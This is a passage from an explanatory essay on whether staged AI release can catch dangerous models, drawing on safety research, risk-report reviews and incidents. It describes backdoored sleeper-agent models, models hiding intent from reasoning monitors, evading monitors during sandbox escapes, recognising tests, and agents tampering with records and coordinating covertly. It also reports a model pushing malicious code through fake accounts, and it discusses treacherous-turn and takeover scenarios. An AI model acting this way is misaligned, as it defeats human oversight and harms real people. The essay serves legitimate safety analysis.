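Different checks can easily share blind spots. The automated tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos Preview before internal use imitated long working sessions poorly, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. According to Anthropic's essay, several of the proposed checks work better when a model's written reasoning is transparent. Those checks would therefore all get worse together if models stopped writing down what matters.

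Anthropic's remedy is to test the checks. Researchers who know every check would deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it past all of them. If they succeed, the developer has found a gap in the checks. Anthropic wrote that a failed attempt is only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many ways and the researchers will have tried only a few.

### When a repair hides the fault

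These figures describe models that developers have tested but not yet repaired. Suppose each repair of a visible fault cures it 60% of the time, hides it from the checks 20% of the time, and leaves it visible 20% of the time. If the fault is still visible, the developer tries again. Out of 100 models with visible faults, the first round cures 60 and hides the fault in 20. The second round cures 12 of the remaining 20 and hides the fault in another 4. If repairs continue until no fault is visible, all 100 models pass the checks, but 25 of them are still faulty.

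In the example with three independent checks, 805 of the 1,000 models pass at the first attempt, and about 5 of those are faulty. The other 195 pass only after repairs, and about 49 of those are faulty. The two groups' final test results look the same, but a repaired model is nearly 40 times as likely to be faulty as one that never needed repair. Anyone deciding at a gate should therefore consider whether a model needed repairs to pass, as well as whether it passed.

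Discarding the faulty version and training a new one can help, because the new model has not been adjusted to pass the checks. If each new model has the same 20% chance of a fault, one that passes the three checks has a 0.7% chance of being faulty, no matter how many attempts came before it. However, a long series of failures suggests that the training method is worse than the developer assumed. If the method produces a faulty model 90% of the time, about a fifth of the models that pass are faulty.

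Anthropic was worried about a related problem it called selection pressure. Every time developers change the training in response to a check and try again, they slightly favour models that the check can't catch. The essay suggests that a developer with excellent versions of all the proposed checks might repeat this thousands of times without doing much damage, but that with only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of attempts could be too many.

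No one knows how often repairs cure faults and how often they hide them, but experiments show that both happen. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to give a hostile answer whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. They then searched for other prompts that produced the same answer and trained the model not to give it. The model stopped giving the hostile answer to those prompts but still gave it when the real marker appeared. A tester who did not know the marker would have thought the repair had worked.

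*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault that arose by itself, in a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. When the researchers penalised the model for such thoughts, it cheated less at first. With stronger optimisation, it learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and went on cheating, so the penalty had done more to hide the cheating than to reduce it.

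Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, where they taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about principles against deception before acting. The model's rate of secretly breaking rules fell from 13% to 0.4%, including in kinds of test the training had not covered. But it also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

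These experiments support the part of Anthropic's plan in which developers look for the cause of a warning. If a badly designed task has taught a model to cheat, developers can fix the task. Punishing the model whenever a monitor catches it is easier, but it also trains the model against the monitor. Even a repair that addresses the cause may be incomplete. Anthropic found signs that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were cheating on programming tasks, and according to the essay, changes to the fine-tuning only partly reduced the problem.

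Companies sometimes fail to keep their checks out of training. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists problems that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including that it had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading ("quite a lot", in his words) and had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. If a model is rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks, harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that the model has no harmful intentions.

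Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees the same difficulty in the test results that companies publish. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game existing tests.

Sometimes a fault remains after developers have found it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes break-ins by the company's models partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards but had not fixed them in the models that were in use.

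### Replaying old conversations through a new model

If repairs can teach a model to pass familiar tests, developers need tests that look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes one such test. The researchers took users' real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply.

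An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and an AI grader counted cases of 20 known kinds, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they graded real conversations with it in the same way and compared the results.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers did not replay all of them. About 700,000 were real conversations with GPT-5.4, which they used to check their forecasts for that model. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers improved their method after the release but finalized their forecasts before looking at the results.

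Across three releases, the forecasts correlated closely with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The researchers also compared the method with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and cover only disallowed content, such as hate or harassment. Of the 13 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the usual tests in 7.

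For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared simulation with a simpler method that was harder to beat, which was to assume that every fault would be as common as in the previous model. Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 faults, but it was no better on the overall measure they had chosen in advance. Many rates had hardly changed, so assuming no change was often a good guess. Simulation was more useful for faults whose rates changed a lot, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

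The simulation forecast one fault well and another badly. GPT-5.2 had lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. The other fault was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 had done this 11 times in every 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7, but the real figure was 35. A developer relying on that forecast would have expected the fault to nearly disappear, but its rate roughly tripled.

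Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. After separating the causes, they estimated that with a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. That would make this an engineering problem, and they say they have since corrected the main mismatch they suspected.

The conversations at least did not look like tests. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with about 99% or more of the traditional evaluations. Random conversations can also turn up faults that nobody is looking for, unlike the old incidents that OpenAI replays to check its repairs. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, but this is a single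 success, found in hindsight, with a fairly common fault.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of the 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers claimed only that this ruled out new faults more common than 0.003%, a limit about seven times the roughly 0.0004% given by the rule of three. They assumed that the audit would detect a new fault if it appeared at least ten times, not that it would catch a single bad reply among hundreds of thousands. They also allowed for up to ten different new faults. A fault just below their limit would still appear nearly 300 times in a day of ten million replies.

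Simulation is unlikely to reveal very rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Choosing riskier conversations and correcting for that choice afterwards might help, but not if the failure depends on a new ability or tool that never came up in the old conversations. A more capable model may well have such abilities, and people may ask it for different things.

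The graders also rely on a model's written reasoning to recognise some kinds of deception, so they could miss deception if that reasoning concealed the model's intentions. The simulation usually covers only the next reply, so it can't show how a long task gradually goes wrong.

Agents that use tools are especially hard to simulate, because letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had access to aids such as the original session, the code and past tool responses, an AI judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. But realistic tool responses would not have brought together hundreds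 of agents that nobody expected to meet, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* that it has begun to use simulation in its safety reviews, alongside targeted tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. That is a sensible role for simulation, because it measures faults that turn up once in several thousand replies, but developers still have to search for rarer ones.

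### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic had to combine several kinds of evidence in its August 2026 model assessment, which covered Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 as of 15 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether a model might have a severe fault that affects its behaviour in most situations without anyone knowing. Anthropic called this "very unlikely" and gave four reasons.

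Two of the reasons, experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment of the current ones, each made such a fault unlikely. The other two, its experience with adversarially designed training and its examination of how it had trained these particular models, each made the fault "somewhat unlikely".

Four moderate reasons can together make a strong case, as three imperfect checks can, but only if they would not all be wrong at once. A fault that models can hide from testers would undermine both the record of earlier models and the assessment of the new ones. Anthropic itself acknowledged that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, that relevant traits might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thought.

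Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

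They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. If the methods would have missed it, a clean result is weak evidence of safety. In the invented example above, a clean result from a check that caught faults only 10% of the time would lower the chance of a hidden fault from 20% to just 18%. METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, partly because the model might have recognised that it was in a test.

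The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the fuller access that embedded evaluators now have. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The internal version did make them more worried about Anthropic's monitoring, because it included examples withheld from the public that suggested the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

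A developer that argues a model is safe because its capability is limited has to make the case again for each stronger model. On 5 November, METR published a second review, this time with extensive access to private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the section on AI that does AI research. It again agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and it also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

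## Would a dangerous system show itself while it is still weak?

Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its developers can no longer argue that it is safe because it is weak, and they have to rely more on how earlier, weaker models behaved. The main objection in principle to staged release is that this behaviour may be a poor guide to what a stronger model will do. A weak model may behave well only because it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly.

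### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined how a good safety record could mislead people. An excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, begins with AI systems that drive trucks and fly military drones. Some have terrible accidents, and investigators blame the AI's poor judgement. Engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. People conclude from years of real data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

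A research team then tests an early general AI in a sandbox. As the AI becomes more intelligent, its behaviour gives the team more confidence. Careers and whole industries depend on the project, earlier alarmists have been wrong, and the final test results look excellent. So the team lets the AI out of the sandbox, with disastrous results.

Everyone in the story read the data correctly. Bostrom explains that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and he called this reversal a *treacherous turn*. The AI cooperates while it is weak, but once it is strong enough it strikes without warning or provocation and begins to reshape the world to suit its own goals. More data from before the turn would only have made the team more confident.

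In the simplest version, the AI cooperates because its makers would shut down a weak system that misbehaved. Bostrom added two variations that pose harder problems for developers who learn by observation. In one, the AI expects its makers to replace it with a new design that has similar goals, so it has no reason to avoid being shut down. It might then malfunction on purpose in an interesting and reassuring way. The engineers who examine the failure believe they have learned something valuable and trust the next system more.

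In the other variation, the AI does not pretend at first. Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making a project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do this as the sponsor intended, by giving helpful answers, being delightful and making money. Once it is capable enough, it finds that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain is more reliable. An early test for dishonesty would find nothing, because the AI would not yet have a plan to hide. The flattering version of ChatGPT had a mild fault of this kind, as it won users' approval in a way OpenAI did not want.

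Bostrom's story shows that an AI with a spotless record could still cause a catastrophe, but not that this is likely. To wait for the right moment to act, an AI would need goals that extend beyond its current task, an understanding of its own situation, and enough self-control not to do so too early.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that developers are on course for this kind of disaster. In MIRI's edited version of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". By this he means the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everybody if it is unaligned. Such a system might break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Developers can gather information from weaker systems beforehand,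 but they cannot learn from a failure that kills everyone.

Part of his case is that developers correct a model by grading what it does, and they can't grade an output that kills them. They have to train it where its mistakes are survivable and hope that what it learns still holds where mistakes would be fatal. A more intelligent system also has more options, both in how it acts in the world and in how it thinks, so new faults can appear and ones that developers had patched can return.

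Deception makes dangerous systems harder to detect early, because a system that changes its behaviour to look aligned may hide its other faults too. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky assumed that deception appears about midway through the problems of superintelligence, so about half of them would first appear in systems that may already be hiding things. He thought that some problems might appear only when an AI sees a real chance to kill and replace its makers, which nobody can safely give it.

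Developers could try to produce such problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky acknowledged this possibility, but developers would have to foresee every lethal problem, produce each one in a weak system, and find solutions that still work in a strong one.

Some critics took Yudkowsky to mean that developers can learn nothing about stronger systems from weaker ones. Yudkowsky (2026) rejects that reading in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence). He accepts that developers learn from weaker AI but argues that they will not learn enough. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether to trust them with a billion, because even though their character may not have changed when they receive the larger sum, they can tell that stealing is now worthwhile.

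His other examples come from engineering. NASA's Mars Observer spacecraft cost $813 million, and its builders understood the relevant physics, had experience of earlier probes and could test equipment on the ground. They lost contact with it 330 days into its flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced.

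Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, is closer to staged release because its engineers had planned for later repairs, which they could make by sending new software by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update. AI developers also rely on monitoring, retraining and rolling back a model, and a fault that disables one of those tools is harder to repair than other faults. OpenAI's agents have already tampered with some records of their own commands, though apparently to fool an automated scorer.

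These comparisons with spacecraft are a good warning against complacency, but they don't show how much of what developers learn from one AI model applies to the next. Several commenters on the forum LessWrong made a similar complaint about *Irretrievability*. They thought that the dispute was about quantity and that the essay offered no way to settle it. One of Yudkowsky's defenders compared the matter to paying rent by selling paintings, where everyone agrees that sales bring in money but not on whether they bring in enough.

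### Reasons to expect a warning

The simplest reply, from Bieger and colleagues, is that a baby-level system lacks the skill to hide anything. They also noted that an AI planning to overpower people would have to prepare in secret, and that merely gathering information on the subject could give it away. Today's models are skilled at some things, but a model could be expert at mathematics and still be bad at deceiving people, especially people who can read its records and repeat the same situation a thousand times.

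The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a fuller reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but expected researchers to learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. He argued that companies constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and that this training weeds out systems that hold back. Before anyone has an AI that can design molecular machines, they will therefore have had one that did something slightly less impressive. He also thought it very unlikely that a single failure would suddenly bring doom. By the time an AI could overpower humanity with exotic technology, he expected other AI systems to have either killed people in more ordinary ways or made human research far more advanced.

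Christiano also expected that developers could keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increased, so each correction would only have to hold until the next rather than survive one enormous leap. He thought that researchers could study deception in advance, too. Solving it would let them see the later problems and work on those, while if they failed, they would die before those problems mattered. So even if deception hides half the problems, that adds little to the danger, as long as researchers can solve deception in systems whose failures they can survive.

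The argument about impressive work gives more reason to expect people to notice an AI's abilities than its aims. An AI could do excellent research for years without revealing what it would do with more power. Training also doesn't push a model to do its best on a test of dangerous skills unless it rewards the model for succeeding on that test.

Christiano also conceded that there was a good chance a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, and that the gap between weak and very strong systems might be short. He also thought companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures would not force them to solve it. In his view, this made the institutional problem vastly harder without affecting the scientific one as much, so people might get warnings in time and still not stop.

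One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether an AI that tries to seize power also gets only one attempt, in which case humans would only need to make fewer mistakes than it does. Another commenter agreed that wars work this way but doubted that a failed takeover would lead people to prevent later ones for good. Other AIs might try after the first one failed, and humanity could not recover from a single loss.

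### Making the try less critical

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what a "first critical try" is and whether there has to be one. He points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try of a sort, since anyone who finds out that it contains a deadly poison won't benefit from the lesson. Nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. People have also succeeded at hard things the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in situations that were less dangerous but similar enough. The worry about AI therefore depends on whether developers can learn enough in safer conditions. They might not if, for example, the AI is actively working to prevent it.

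For Carlsmith, the critical moment is when AI gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning roughly that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Before then AI can't take over, but afterwards people are safe only if it doesn't choose to. Whether an AI has this advantage depends on the world around it as well as its own ability, so people can influence when, or whether, the moment comes.

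| Situation | What disaster would require | What would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| One AI could take over alone | That AI tries | Keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
| Several AIs could take over by working together | They all try, and they coordinate | Cutting off unmonitored communication, and relying less on AI agents to restrain other AI agents |
| Several AIs could do it without coordinating, within a short time | Many seek power at about the same time, for instance during a war | Little that is easy, because cutting off communication is not enough |
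| Several AIs could do it without coordinating, over a long time | Many seek power, one after another | Noticing and correcting each attempt before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over, but he is less hopeful about preventing groups of AIs from being able to. A company may need a superintelligent AI to defend itself against a superintelligent hacker, and another to supervise its own AI assistants. The defenders could then take over together if they wanted to and could coordinate. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but the agents found a server where they could leave each other notes.

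He also mentions that an advantage may arrive gradually. Each system in a series might have a somewhat better chance of succeeding than the last, and developers may not know when they have passed the point that matters. This gradual increase helps in that an early AI that tries with a 5% chance of success will probably fail, and people will probably learn from the attempt. But developers will also get no warning that the next gate is the critical one.

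For staged release, the most useful point in this analysis is that limits on tools, permissions and communication can postpone the critical try while capability keeps growing. This leaves more time for observation, but the extra observations are less useful if AI systems become better at hiding things from the observers during that time.

### Which comes first, deception or danger?

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Carlsmith all accept that there may be failures nobody can repair. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether AI systems will be able to deceive their developers before or after they can do great harm, and about what developers will see in between.

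Suppose a series of models grows steadily more capable. At level *a*, a model first tries to deceive its developers. At level *d*, its deception reliably works. At level *h*, it could do irreparable harm. Between *a* and *d*, developers can catch models lying and study why. The AI researcher Sam Marks expects there to be such a period. He is quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay as saying that deceptive behaviour may arise before AI systems can "competently deceive us", which would give people some chances to try again.

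A dangerous model may become able to deceive its developers reliably before it can do great harm. In that case, developers have to solve the problem while their tests can still detect it. After that, the model will pass their tests whatever it intends, and it can become capable of great harm without another warning. If it becomes capable of great harm first, developers who look can catch it because it still lies poorly, but even a clumsy attempt at harm could be a disaster.

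Bostrom's strategic AI leaves no window, because it does not try until it expects to succeed. *a* can come much earlier than *d* only if models misjudge their chances, act on impulse, or have some reason to act early. Weak models probably do misjudge their chances, which is the best reason to expect warnings from them. This also suggests that warnings will become rarer as models get better at judging their chances.

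### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when watched has to be able to tell when it is being watched. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This isn't deception in itself, and developers may even want a model to point out that a scenario looks artificial, but it becomes a problem when it changes how the model behaves.

For Anthropic's November 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test seemed to have shaped a concrete choice. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score. Among earlier models, the share was 36% for Claude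 Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

OpenAI reported a similar change in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). There were more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

cheema credits Anthropic with making an effort to measure awareness but objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of its effect. A reader learns that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is in a test. If it did, awareness would be harmless, and tests would remain a good guide to real use. A count of how often awareness mattered can't show how far a model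 is from that ideal.

### The Mythos 5 test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied a July 2026 hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about a fifth of its runs. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic notes that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time but no longer does. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that in the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

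The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Both problems were especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

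In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well during testing and then behaves badly in the real world. Mythos 5 instead attacked real people while believing, or claiming to believe, that it was in a test. If it sincerely believed this, it was reckless about checking. If the belief was an excuse, its written reasoning was a poor guide to why it acted. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a tester who dismissed every attack that the model described as simulated would have dismissed this attack on real people.

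Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the drop in attacks came from better training or from awareness of the test.

A lower attack rate in testing could mean that a model is safer or only that it recognises tests more often. Suppose, hypothetically, that an older model recognises the test in 20% of runs. It attacks in 5% of those runs and 25% of the others, for an overall rate of 21% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25%). A newer model attacks in only 9% of runs. Better training could explain the drop if the newer model still recognises the test in 20% of runs but attacks in only 10% of the runs where it does not (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10%). But a model with the old inclinations would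 also attack in 9% of runs if it recognised the test in 80% of them (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25%). In real use, with no test to recognise, the better-trained model would attack in 10% of similar situations and the other in 25%.

Newer models remark more often that they are being tested, which makes it more plausible that they attack less because they recognise the tests. But in Mythos 5, the idea that the targets were simulated went along with attacking them. If that idea makes models more willing to attack, then newer models that recognise more tests and still attack less must have improved by more than the figures suggest. Researchers could test this by suppressing the internal signals of awareness and running the same scenario again. Until they know whether awareness makes attacks more or less likely, they can't correct for it.

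### Reasoning that stays out of sight

When tests become less informative, developers can still monitor a model's *chain of thought*, which is what it writes as it works through a problem. This exposed what OpenAI's agents were doing when investigators finally read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a new but fragile opportunity for safety and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

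In a May 2026 report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI described how oversight might deteriorate, drawing partly on 25 expert interviews. In December it reported that the deterioration had begun. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch it. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

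The researchers used mathematics problems to test how much a model can work out without writing anything down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

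Astra's performance on mathematics problems doesn't establish that it could work out a 40-minute plan to deceive someone without writing down its reasoning. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can only catch what the model needs to write down, and models need to write down less than they used to.

AISI also asked models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

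In another experiment, the researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version had its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 of every 100 runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, so the rate has not risen with every new model.

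Developers can avoid some causes of this decline. Baker and colleagues showed that penalising a model for its thoughts teaches it to hide them, and a company can choose not to do that. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, found that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pre-training. This link is harder to avoid because companies improve pre-training to make their models more capable in general. A developer may therefore become unable to see some of a model's reasoning without having done anything wrong.

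In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) wrote that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. Both could be true, but much of the evidence that models are getting safer comes from monitoring them, and that evidence becomes less reliable as monitoring gets harder.

The evidence so far favours Christiano and Marks on the order of events. Models have disguised commands, set up fake accounts and tried to fool scorers while METR still thinks they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had used deception as an example of a problem that would not naturally appear at safe capability levels, but clumsy forms of it have appeared. Most of these attempts served a narrow task, such as passing a test, rather than a long-term plan. But the AISI results suggest that the clumsy period may be short, and developers have not yet solved the problem.

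### How large is a step?

How much developers can learn while systems are still weak depends on how quickly the systems become more capable. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once pictured AGI arriving in a single moment, when systems would leap from toy problems to changing the world, but had come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress comes in a leap, developers can only practice for it by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

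But continuous progress can still be fast. Yudkowsky's example is the German invasion of France in 1940. French commanders expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the forests of the Ardennes, which would give them time to move troops to meet it. The German soldiers crossed the border continuously, one battalion after another, and still got through too quickly for France to respond. One of the essay's commenters restated the point in terms of control theory, saying that controllers lose a system when it drifts off course faster than they can correct it.

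The drift may have sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for its models' *pre-training loss* on OpenAI's own code. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR used the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

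The capability added in each stage is roughly the rate of progress multiplied by the time between gates. If capability grew seven times faster and a company still held a gate every six months, each stage would add as much capability as three and a half years of progress did before. To keep its stages as small as before, the company would need a gate every 26 days. These figures are only illustrative, because loss is a rough guide to capability and a given fall in loss can bring a useful new skill or hardly any change.

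Faster progress also shortens the window in which models are bad at deceiving people. Suppose that window would last two years at the old pace. A company with a gate every six months would then have four chances to study clumsy deception. At seven times the pace, the window lasts about three and a half months, and there is only a 57% chance that even one gate falls within it.

Developers can also check models between gates, by testing snapshots during training and monitoring models in use. Christiano expected AI that speeds up AI research to speed up alignment research as well. Companies can run automated tests faster by buying more computing power, but that doesn't speed up a laboratory trial with human volunteers or reveal sooner a fault that appears only after months of ordinary work. As AI development speeds up, more of these slower results arrive after the company has already replaced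 the model.

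## Is it better to learn from use or to wait?

A developer could also wait for results that take a long time to arrive before making the next release. Waiting protects people from faults that nobody has found yet, but it delays a useful product, and it may reveal nothing if a fault appears only when people use the system. Releasing the system reveals such faults sooner and gives society a chance to adapt, but it also exposes people to those faults, and most of these people never agreed to take part in a test.

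### OpenAI's case for releasing early

OpenAI calls its policy *iterative deployment*, which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* gives three reasons for the policy: the company learns about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people receive the benefits. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, expands on the second reason, saying that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adjust the economy and put regulation in place.

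In *LLMs beyond the lab* (2025), the philosopher Joost Mollen explains why laboratory tests can't replace use. Standard tests check for abilities that the testers already know about, and their results may not hold in a school or an office. A test of a quality such as "fairness" may measure something else. Testing a model can't reveal some effects at all, such as lost jobs, because they depend on what employers do with the model.

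OpenAI's best evidence comes from the long-running model that kept getting round its restrictions. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must also watch systems in use and be ready to pause them. But only some of the company's staff were using that model, so the case supports limited use more than public release. The argument about adaptation does require public release, because society can't get used to a system that only its developer's staff have used.

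OpenAI called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive, and said the risks of some future models might outweigh their benefits. It said it might restrict such models to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies that the models had developed.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, agreed with most of the 2025 essay but objected to its account of GPT-2. OpenAI attributed its caution in 2019 to the mistaken belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage replied that the staged release of GPT-2 was iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He feared that the company was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to wait would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance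 Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and changes are minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's new systems would always differ so little from the previous ones.

### People who never agreed

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned about AI risks, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Researchers who experiment on people normally need informed consent and an ethics committee's approval. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI companies constantly experiment without these checks.

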